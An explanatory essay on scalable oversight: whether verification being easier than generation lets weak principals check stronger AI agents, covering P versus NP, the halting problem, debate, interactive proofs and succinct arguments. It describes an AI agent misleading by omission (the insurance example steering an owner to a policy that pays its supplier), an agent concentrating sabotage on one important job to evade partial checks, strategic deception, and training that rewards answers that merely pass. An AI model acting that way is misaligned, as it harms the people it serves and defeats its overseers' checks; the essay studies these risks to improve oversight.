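# Whether verification being easier than generation lets weak principals check strong agents

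## What is the hope, and what does it take to check a claim?

Verification means checking a proposed answer, and generation means producing one. For many problems, verification takes far less effort. AI safety researchers hope that this difference could let a person use a far more capable AI system without having to trust it. The system would produce answers, and the person would check each one before acting on it.

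The argument is that a person can check a system's answers even when they could not have found those answers themselves. If they accept only answers that pass the check, it does not matter how the system found them or whether it was trying to help, because a bad answer will fail either way. The person gains from the system's greater ability and relies only on their own ability to check.

People who work with language models already reason this way about ordinary mistakes. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook, a consultant who evaluates these models for clients, accepts that generative AI is unreliable but considers this tolerable where checking an answer takes far less effort than generating it. The safety version of the argument is more ambitious because it must cover systems that may be working against the person. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden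 Karnofsky compares humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a company. One of his hopes is that the child could have the candidates criticise each other, then identify the best one by verifying only some basic factual claims.

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike observes that AI progress does not raise the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate, and he expects the method to start failing once models work beyond that level. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for techniques that would let people keep supervising models past that point. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, states that these techniques are viable only if verification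 is easier than generation. Whether verification is easier in general is disputed, though some cases are settled.

### A Sudoku and a factored number

A Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid with some digits already in place. The solver has to complete it so that every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the missing digits can take an evening, but checking someone else's finished grid takes a few minutes and no special skill. The checker looks for repeats in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, which makes 27 groups of nine cells, or 243 readings. The checker must also remember to compare the finished grid with the original puzzle, because someone who could not solve the puzzle might copy a correct grid from a different one, and that grid would pass all 27 tests.

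The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives a starker example, the number 13,717,421. A reader has no quick way to tell whether it is the product of two smaller numbers, but can check on paper that it equals 3,607 × 3,803. Finding those factors by trying the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) would take 504 attempts. The gap between checking and finding widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook's version uses two primes of a thousand digits each. A computer can confirm in a split second that they multiply to the given product, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on that fact.

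Neither check depends on who supplied the answer. Multiplying the proposed factors shows if they are correct, whether they came from a liar or an honest friend.

### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, makes this difference precise. It deals with yes-or-no questions of every length and how the work grows as the question gets longer. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat polynomial time as roughly equivalent to "fast".

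The class P contains the types of question that some procedure answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is a piece of evidence, sent once, with which a checker can confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. "Does this Sudoku, of whatever size, have a solution?" belongs to NP, and the completed grid is the certificate. Put more exactly, a type of question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test V such that

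the answer to question x is "yes" if and only if there is a certificate w, no longer than some fixed power of the length of x, for which V(x, w) accepts.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is a certificate, because the checker can look up each of the 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A fast method for this problem, or for any of tens of thousands of equivalent ones, would yield a fast method for all of them.

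The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". If the employee reports that no such group exists, there is no list of names to hand over, and nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would work in every case. Cook raises the same difficulty when he asks how anyone trying to prove that a problem has no solution can know they have looked hard enough. Some problems do allow such evidence. In linear programming, where the task is to maximise a quantity under simple constraints, the solver can supply a certificate that no better solution exists, and a phone could check what a much larger machine found.

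Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can work out the answer alone can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, every question whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most complexity theorists conjecture that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow believes it and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. His confidence fell from 97 to 95 per cent after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, and rose a point when AI systems proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in November 2026. Unlike Fortnow, he thinks a proof of P ≠ NP itself might come soon.

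A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs a check for the task at hand that they can carry out themselves. The conjecture that P differs from NP matters less to them, because it concerns how quickly the time needed for the hardest cases grows as problems get larger. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P might differ from NP while existing programs still handle the cases people care about well.

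### What every check needs

Unlike a Sudoku, many requests to an AI system don't come with rules for judging the answer. Before anyone can check the answer to such a request, someone has to supply a stated claim, a standard of correctness, and a test the checker can carry out.

The claim has to be explicit, and it has to be the one the person cares about. Mathematicians have recently encountered this in practice with Lean, a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify each step. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case the computer verifies a proof of a different theorem from the one intended. The check can work perfectly and still verify the wrong claim, as with the Sudoku grid copied from another puzzle.

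A standard of correctness, or specification, is a precise statement of what counts as a correct or acceptable result. "Each digit once in every row" is a specification. "A good insurance policy for me" is not yet one, but the buyer could turn part of it into one by writing down the cover they need and the most they would pay. A check against that list would not cover anything the buyer left off it.

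The checker must also be able to perform the test with the time, skill and information they have. Someone can make this easier by doing the hard work once in advance. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a competition problem and test cases for a piece of software, which make solutions quick to check. Wei is interested in which tasks developers can train AI systems to do, and one property he lists is that the result of the check should track the real quality of the solution as closely as possible. This matters at least as much to someone relying on the answer, because some bad answers will pass a test that only loosely tracks quality, and a capable system is well equipped to find them.

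The algebraic result that moved Aaronson's estimate had all three. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs on the same day. A day later, Aaronson prefaced his sketch of the techniques with "from what little I understand so far". He still regarded the proofs as certified beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand, because a computer had checked Lean versions of both. This illustrates the hope, since experts had good reason to accept a result before they had absorbed it. They still had to check that the Lean statement was the right theorem, but that is a much smaller job than following the proof.

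A claim can pass a check without the checker understanding why it is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *millennium problems* page gives two reasons for wanting a proof, certainty and understanding. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was technically correct but learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but someone who has to decide what to ask next is in a weaker position.

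### Provers and verifiers

In complexity theory, the prover is the strong, untrusted party that makes a claim, and the verifier is the weak party that checks it. Theorists judge a proof system by two properties.

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim of the kind in question.
- **Soundness:** no prover, whatever it wants and however capable it is, can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with a small stated probability.

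A verifier must be both sound and complete to be useful, since it could be sound by rejecting every claim or complete by accepting every claim. The Sudoku check is both, with zero probability of error, because every solvable puzzle has a filled grid that passes and no grid passes for an unsolvable puzzle.

The definition of soundness allows for error because some verifiers make random choices, as they do in interactive proofs, where the verifier questions the prover over several rounds. Repeating the test can make this error very small. If a false claim passes one run with probability at most one half, it passes all of twenty independent runs with probability below one in a million.

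The hope depends on soundness. Soundness holds against every possible prover, so the verifier doesn't need a theory of the prover's goals. Soundness is also a property of the claims the prover makes.

### A loyal agent, and one insurance policy

Outside mathematics, people usually want an AI system to act for them, not just make true statements. The principal is the person the system acts for. The agent is the AI system, assumed here to be more capable than the principal. The supplier is the company that builds or runs the agent, and it may gain from the agent's choices.

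As a working definition, loyalty means acting for the principal's interests rather than anyone else's when the two conflict. It covers what the agent looks for, offers and leaves unsaid, so an agent can be disloyal without lying.

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to find a new insurance policy. The agent searches 400 offers and recommends one at $1,240 a year. It truthfully tells the owner that this policy meets their needs and costs less than their current one. It does not mention that another of the 400 offers is equivalent and costs $1,150. The supplier earns $60 if the owner takes the $1,240 policy and nothing if they take the $1,150 one.

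The owner can check everything they have heard. They compare the policy with a list of the cover they need, and its price with their last bill. The claims are explicit, the standards are clear, and the checks take 15 minutes. The recommendation passes and the owner accepts it, but they pay $90 a year more than they had to.

Soundness held here, because the owner accepted no false claim. The agent never said that no equivalent offer among the 400 was cheaper, which would have been false. If the owner had demanded that claim, they could not have checked it from the one offer they had seen, because it is a universal claim, one about every case. The opposite claim, that something better was available, would have been easy to prove. The $1,150 quotation is a certificate for it that the owner could have read in minutes, but only the agent had the quotation.

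These facts also don't show why the agent chose as it did. It may have favoured the policy that paid its supplier, or it may have compared the offers badly and missed the cheaper one. Either way, the owner loses the same $90 and could check the same statements.

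## Is checking an answer always easier than producing one?

Checking an answer sometimes takes as much work as producing it, or far more. In one of Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, because the checker has to redo the addition. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a few seconds, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

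Wei treats these as exceptions to a common pattern. John Wentworth, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend, thinks the pattern appears common largely because of the examples people choose.

### Programs that halt

The conjecture that P ≠ NP compares finding a solution with checking one only for problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that people who have thought a lot about P and NP often mistakenly conclude that verification is easier than generation for all problems. Wentworth's narrower version is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Even this is slightly too strong, since NP includes all of P, where finding a solution is also easy.

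His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, which means it eventually stops instead of running forever. The task is trivial, since one instruction to print "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every program, whether it halts.

To prove this, suppose a program H could take the text of any program, along with an input, and always answer correctly whether the program would halt on that input. Someone could then use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If H answers "halts", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D halts. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

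The same limit applies to almost anything a person might want to know about a program's behaviour. Suppose a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Whether a program ever prints its owner's password is one example. A procedure that could decide this for every program could also be used to solve the halting problem. To test whether a program halts, one would remove everything it prints and add an instruction at the end to print the password. The altered program prints the password exactly when the original halts.

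In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato describe a verifier as a program that takes another program and a statement about it, and answers either "true" or "don't know". They prove that, for properties of the kind Rice's theorem covers, no verifier can be sound and also confirm every true statement. A verifier can still be sound if it answers "don't know" to some true statements.

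They also prove a result that seems to go against Wentworth's. When both parties start from the same program, finding a true and informative statement about it is at least as hard as checking a proposed one, and strictly harder if there are infinitely many statements to choose from. Anyone with a method for finding such statements can check a proposed one by running the method and seeing whether the result implies it. Wentworth's example differs because the generator chooses the program and the verifier has to work with the one it is given. One commenter on his post objects that "find a solution to a given problem" has become "find a problem that has a given solution".

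A principal who asks an agent to write software is still in the position of Wentworth's verifier, because the agent chooses what to submit. Cousot and colleagues' method for turning finding into checking would not help a weak principal much either, since it consists of redoing the finder's work.

### "Try again"

But the principal does not have to decide every case. One reply under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* compares the halting problem with a request for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. A worker can easily make a 12-inch pile, and anyone can see that it is tall enough. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the person who asked for it could request a taller pile instead.

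The commenter would treat a puzzling program the same way. A short program could search through every possible proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halt if it finds a contradiction. Almost every mathematician expects this program to run forever, but watching it run would never confirm that. A principal who asked for a program that halts could reject this one.

Another commenter suggests the simple rule of accepting only programs that contain no loops and never call themselves. Every program that passes will halt, because no instruction runs more than once. The rule is sound but far from complete, since it rejects many programs that also halt.

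A principal can accept more answers if it asks for evidence. As another commenter notes, it is easy to make a number that is the product of exactly two primes, but hard to confirm this from the number alone. The person who made the number could prove it by handing over the two primes. It is similarly hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so many websites limit visitors to a simpler formatting language that leaves much less room for harm.

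Limiting an agent to work that is easy to check makes it less useful. Programs without loops, for example, are easy to approve but cannot do much, and people turn to a more capable agent for work they cannot do themselves. The principal gains less from the agent's ability as the check rejects more good work.

### What an adversary changes

Sending doubtful work back helps only if bad work looks doubtful, and an agent that wants a bad program accepted will submit one that looks fine. In the discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, another participant raises this objection to the "try again" reply, arguing that an adversary will look for cases that "fool not only my verifier, but myself". On this view, the halting example matters because the checker has to handle any submission, including one an opponent designed to fool them.

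The same participant thinks checking is easy in everyday cases because standards are low. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The sand-pile commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

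Whether a meaningful chance of detection is enough depends on how much harm one bad submission can do. Suppose a check catches 30 per cent of sabotaged work. If the checks are independent, an agent that sabotages ten jobs has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting away with all of them, but an agent that waits and sabotages a single important job has a 70 per cent chance of going undetected. A principal could accept that risk for routine purchases, but not for an irreversible action.

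Someone who hides a flaw in a program can also put all their effort into one place, while the reviewer has to cover the whole program. But once somebody has found the flaw, confirming it is usually much easier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same observation about bugs and suggests that a second language model could point out possible ones for a person to assess.

A critic can help by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a line that lets an outsider read your files. The person can test that claim by trying the attack, whereas checking that the program has no security holes means ruling out every possible one. A commenter asks where this process ends. The programmer fixes each flaw the critic finds until the critic finds nothing more. The person then needs a reason to believe that no flaws remain, which is the claim they could not check to begin with.

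The process also depends on people recognising a flaw when someone shows it to them. The sand-pile commenter asked for examples of software where this is hard, and had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that do something malicious. Laypeople could recognise those attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The sceptical participant answered that a lack of known examples proves little, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws they could not recognise. They offered unreliable juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people cannot always tell which lawyer is right. A third commenter replied that courts might explain the criteria badly, or jurors might ignore them. The contest is better evidence than the juries because anyone can run the code and see what it does. However, humans wrote the entries, and a more capable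 system might hide malicious behaviour better.

### Refrigerators and outsourced code

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies his argument to things people buy. He compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has proposed ways for people to delegate work to AI systems, including making AI safe. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, and that this one difference explains most of their other disagreements about AI. Christiano did not reply under the post, and one commenter who shares much of his optimism thinks the post misdescribes Christiano's view.

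Wentworth claims that if he researched almost any product in his house in depth, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, he would find it worse than it should be, in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to correct them. He and Christiano have argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose, which blow indoor air out through the hose and cause warm outside air to leak in to replace it. Someone standing in front of the machine feels only the cold air.

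He expects the same from delegated alignment research, where people who do not know what to look for will accept work that is bad in ways they cannot see.

Several commenters think he is attacking the wrong claim. One argues that a refrigerator's hidden faults matter little unless making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another points out that people can tell a water bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make either. These examples support the claim that checking is easier than making, but checking can still be too hard. If a principal would need 10,000 hours to produce some work and 500 hours to check it properly, checking is 20 times easier, but a principal with one free afternoon still cannot do it.

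The examples also concern qualities that the buyer can see. Wei observes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, although building it takes a team of engineers years. But a layperson who sees that photographs load still can't tell whether the site is passing their messages to someone else.

Wentworth tells a commenter that his argument needs only one important property to be hard to check, not most of them, if people's survival depends on that one. His candidates include strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI system. A defender of the optimistic side answers that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect, and that developers could use what they detect to learn how often their training methods produce deceptive systems and change the methods. One participant on that side rates the chance that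 simply selecting for non-deceptive behaviour will work as "pretty low", but also thinks there may not be much deception to catch.

Wentworth's examples are hard to check for different reasons. In the refrigerator example, he cannot write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him according to his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that it was, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. A commenter points out that more computing power would not help him, because he lacks a formula for scoring refrigerators. If he had one, he could score them all and take the highest.

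When a contractor sends him a large piece of C code, he could in principle write a specification and use formal verification tools to check the code against it. In practice, he reports, writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still be suspicious of the tools' assumptions. In another of his cases, the standard is clear but the information needed to check the work is missing. A hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, the worker who made one of the connectors cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they did their job correctly.

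A programmer in the same discussion says the answer can change within a single project. They can usually review a colleague's code much faster than they could write it. But they need to know the plan for the whole project to judge whether the feature was the right one to build, and they would rather decide for themselves whether the company should make the product at all than check someone else's decision. A principal who hires a more capable agent to make plans as well as carry them out will face more of these broader questions.

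Delegation can still be worthwhile despite these problems. One commenter reports that researching popular products mostly turns up good design decisions they had not appreciated. A product with hidden faults can still be better than anything the buyer could make. But a fault that makes a product slightly less comfortable is easier to accept than a fault in an AI system's safety.

Another commenter denies that delegating safety research depends on easy checking. If people have aligned AI systems twice as capable as themselves, those systems can help align systems four times as capable. If they haven't, more research by humans alone is unlikely to change much. This argument assumes that AI improves gradually and that nobody can slow it down. It also relies on the first systems being loyal, so it does little to help a principal who hoped checking would make loyalty unnecessary.

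### How approval selects the checker's mistakes

A check that works well on ordinary mistakes can fail badly when someone uses it to choose among many candidates. Suppose a checker approves every good answer and one bad answer in a hundred. A colleague submits 200 answers, half of them good. The checker approves the 100 good answers and about one bad one, so roughly 1 per cent of the approved answers are bad.

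Now suppose the task is so hard that only one candidate answer in a thousand is good, and a system generates 100,000 candidates. The checker approves all 100 good answers and about 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. It is as accurate as before, but 91 per cent of the answers it approves are bad.

Training can make this worse. If a developer rewards a model whenever the checker approves, a bad answer that passes gets the same reward as a good one, and the model learns to produce more of both. The error rate of one in a hundred no longer applies, because it came from bad answers that nobody had selected for their ability to pass. Once the model submits only answers that pass, approval doesn't help distinguish the good ones from the bad. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as the manufacturers of the goods in Wentworth's house did not need to plot against him, because buyers rewarded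 the qualities they could see.

The calculation depends heavily on the share of good answers among the candidates, and a capable system does not produce answers at random. For many tasks, doing the work well is the easiest way to get approval. If a customer will try a key in the door, for example, the locksmith's easiest option is to cut the right key. Faking good work also becomes harder as the checker gets more time and help, so a fake that passes a ten-minute review might be caught during a month of criticism.

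People can also recognise good work that they could not have produced, even without a formal test. Many physicists can see why general relativity explains the observations, but very few could have come up with it. This is a good reason to expect useful research from AI systems whose proposals people can examine at length. It is weaker evidence that people can check an adversary's work, because Einstein was not looking for a false theory that would convince physicists. Testing the work also does not reveal whether the agent did something else in secret, just as trying a new key does not reveal whether the locksmith kept a copy.

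### Verifier's law

The same dependence on checks affects what AI systems become good at. Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in his sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
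- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewarded attempts. Fast checks that run in parallel allow more attempts, and accurate checks make each attempt more informative. If a check can only pass or fail an answer, developers can still get a graded score by averaging the results over many problems.

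Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and builds on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so the system can try a huge number of them.

As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. He also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few well-known tests of hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since Wei gives no measure of verifiability. Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks that are hard to check. The law is still a plausible account of where progress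 comes fastest, and Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks.

An agent's visible competence may therefore be a poor guide to the qualities that nobody checked. The developer of the insurance agent could easily reward it for recommending policies that include the required cover and cost less than the old one. To reward it for finding the best of the 400 offers, the developer would first need to know which offer that was. The developer could pay people to search the offers in advance and use the results to check the agent's choice during training, even though the homeowner could not check it later. But a supplier that earns $60 when the owner takes the more expensive policy has little reason to pay for that search.

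## How can a weak verifier catch a much stronger liar?

When a prover only hands over a certificate, it knows in advance how the verifier will check it. The verifier can prevent this by also asking random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced this kind of interactive proof in 1985. It lets a verifier check some claims that have no known short certificate.

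The verifier needs both to ask questions and to make random choices. If it chose its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single certificate, so the verifier could check nothing beyond NP. Theorists also expect little gain from a verifier that makes random choices but never asks anything.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. That renaming is a certificate, because a checker can apply it and compare the lines. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic means ruling out every possible renaming, and two graphs with 100 points each have 100! of them, a number with 158 digits. No known type of short certificate does this for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

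For a small example, let the first graph be a hexagon and the second a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points, six lines and two lines at every point. Anyone can see the difference here, but the protocol works in the same way for graphs that are far too large to compare by eye. The prover claims that the graphs are not isomorphic, and the two parties repeat these steps:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
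2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs the verifier started from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the claim is true, a strong enough prover always answers correctly, since a renamed hexagon is still a hexagon. If the prover is lying, both graphs are hexagons, with their points numbered in different orders. There are 60 ways to join six numbered points into a hexagon, and the random renaming produces each with equal probability, whichever graph the verifier chose. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin, so even the most powerful prover can only guess, and it is right half the time. The probability that a lying prover answers correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

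The verifier needed only a coin and the ability to shuffle labels. It ends up almost certain that the graphs are not isomorphic, which it could not have established alone. It does not learn how they differ, because it already knew the right answer to each question it asked.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The graph protocol works only if the coin stays secret. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any protocol with secret coins can be replaced by one with open coins and at most two more rounds. Open coins are safe as long as the prover has to give each answer before it sees the next random choice.

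The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, works like this. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a sum that the verifier has no time to add up. The following example is small enough to do by hand. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3

and add up its values for every combination in which x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that numbers wrap round after 100, so that 115 becomes 14. The four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6, and the sum is 16.

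An honest prover claims 16 and proves it as follows.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open and adds up over the second: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = (X + 3) + (3X + 3). It sends the result, 4X + 6.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 6 + 10 = 16. It then draws a random point from 0 to 100, say 7, where the line has the value 34. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 34.
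3. The prover sends g(7, Y), which is 14Y + 10.
4. The verifier checks that 10 + 24 = 34 and draws another random point, say 5, where this line has the value 80. It then computes g(7, 5) itself. The result is 70 + 7 + 3 = 80, so it accepts.

The verifier evaluated g only once, at a point that was not part of the original sum.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims the sum is 17. It can't send the true line, 4X + 6, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 16 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different line whose values add up to 17, such as 5X + 6. Two different lines agree at most at one of the 101 points, and these two agree only at 0. At the random point 7, the false line gives 41 and the true one gives 34.

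The prover now has to defend a second false claim, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 41. It might send 21Y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. At the random point 5, this line gives 115, which is 14 modulo 101. The verifier calculates g(7, 5) itself and gets 80, so it rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if one of the random points is where a false line meets the true one. The chance is at most 1/101 in each of the two rounds, so at most 2/101 overall, just under 2 per cent. A larger prime makes it smaller. With 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance is below one in 10¹⁸.

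In general, if g has v variables, none raised to a power higher than d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most vd/p. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only one round to the protocol. With 60 variables, the sum has more than a billion billion terms, while the verifier reads 60 short polynomials and evaluates g once.

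### From sums to PSPACE

Sums are useful because many logical claims can be written as sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "a and b" becomes the product ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These rules turn a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the polynomial's values over all combinations of 0s and 1s gives the number of combinations that make the formula true.

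The claim "no combination makes this formula true" therefore means that the sum is 0. With 60 variables, the claim covers more than a billion billion combinations, and the verifier can check it in 60 rounds. The prime only has to be larger than the number of combinations, so that a large count can't wrap round to 0.

Adi Shamir extended the method to claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins". For each "for every", the protocol multiplies two values where the original sum-check adds them. Each multiplication would double the degree of the polynomial and soon make it too long to send, so he added steps that reduce the degree.

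The resulting theorem is IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a prover can prove every "yes" to a polynomial-time verifier in a conversation of this kind. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer in any amount of time, using memory no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem means that a fast verifier with random coins can check any answer that an unlimited prover could work out within such a memory limit. Interactive proofs cannot go beyond this, because a computer with such a limit could go through all the possible conversations one by one and work out the best prover's chance of success, which settles the question without a prover.

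A computer that can answer "yes" in this way can also answer "no", so swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in PSPACE gives another problem in PSPACE. A prover can therefore prove that the first player has a winning strategy in a game with a limited number of moves, or that the first player has none. The same isn't known to hold for NP, where "no" answers may not have certificates as "yes" answers do.

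### Provers that are not all-powerful

In Shamir's protocol, even an honest prover may need exponential time to compute its answers. An AI system can be far more capable than the person it works for and still be unable to do that. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed doubly-efficient proofs to let someone with a weak computer delegate a long calculation to a strong one. In these proofs, an honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster.

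Their protocol treats the calculation as a series of layers, each consisting of additions and multiplications that use the results of the layer below. The prover first makes a claim about the final output. Each run of sum-check then turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until the only claim left is about the original input, which the verifier can check alone. For a calculation with a billion operations in 50 equal layers, this takes about 2,500 short rounds.

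The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, so it saves a lot of work when many operations can run at once and little when each step depends on the one before. The layers also need a regular pattern, because otherwise the verifier would first have to read a description of all billion operations.

All the guarantees so far hold even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, a property that *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls statistical soundness. Computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers call a protocol with only computational soundness an argument, and they accept the weaker guarantee because an argument can be much shorter than a proof.

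Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed how to build succinct arguments, in which the verifier can check any claim in NP by reading far less than its certificate. The prover first rewrites the certificate in a longer, highly redundant form, in which any false claim produces errors almost everywhere. The verifier can then check the claim by looking at a few random places. But if the prover kept the rewritten certificate and only answered questions about it, the prover could make up each answer to suit the question. So before the verifier asks anything, the prover has to send a hash of the rewritten certificate, a short fingerprint computed from it. Each answer then comes with a few more hashes that show it matches the fingerprint.

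This works only if the prover cannot find two different documents with the same fingerprint. A prover that found such a pair could change its answers after seeing the questions. Cryptographers believe that finding one is infeasible for good hash functions, but nobody has proved it.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that the proof systems people use in practice, mainly in blockchains, are succinct arguments of this kind, but without any back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover computes the random questions itself by hashing what it has already written, and sends everything at once. A cheating prover can therefore keep trying in private until it gets questions it can answer. One such system, Flock, is set by default so that cheating successfully would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. When the verifier asks the questions itself,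 the prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier can see, and Guan and colleagues consider a one in 2⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) chance of successful cheating small enough.

### AI discoveries and the assumptions behind succinct arguments

The assumption that a prover cannot solve some problem is more doubtful when the prover is an AI system that may be better at mathematics than anyone who has tried to solve it. In 2026, AI systems produced several results that bear on this assumption.

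In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. It states that, in the worst case, the time needed grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, give the new running time as

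2^O(n/√log n),

where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor were 1, a formula with 1,000 variables would take about 2³¹⁷ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That is a vast improvement, but 2³¹⁷ steps is still far beyond any computer.

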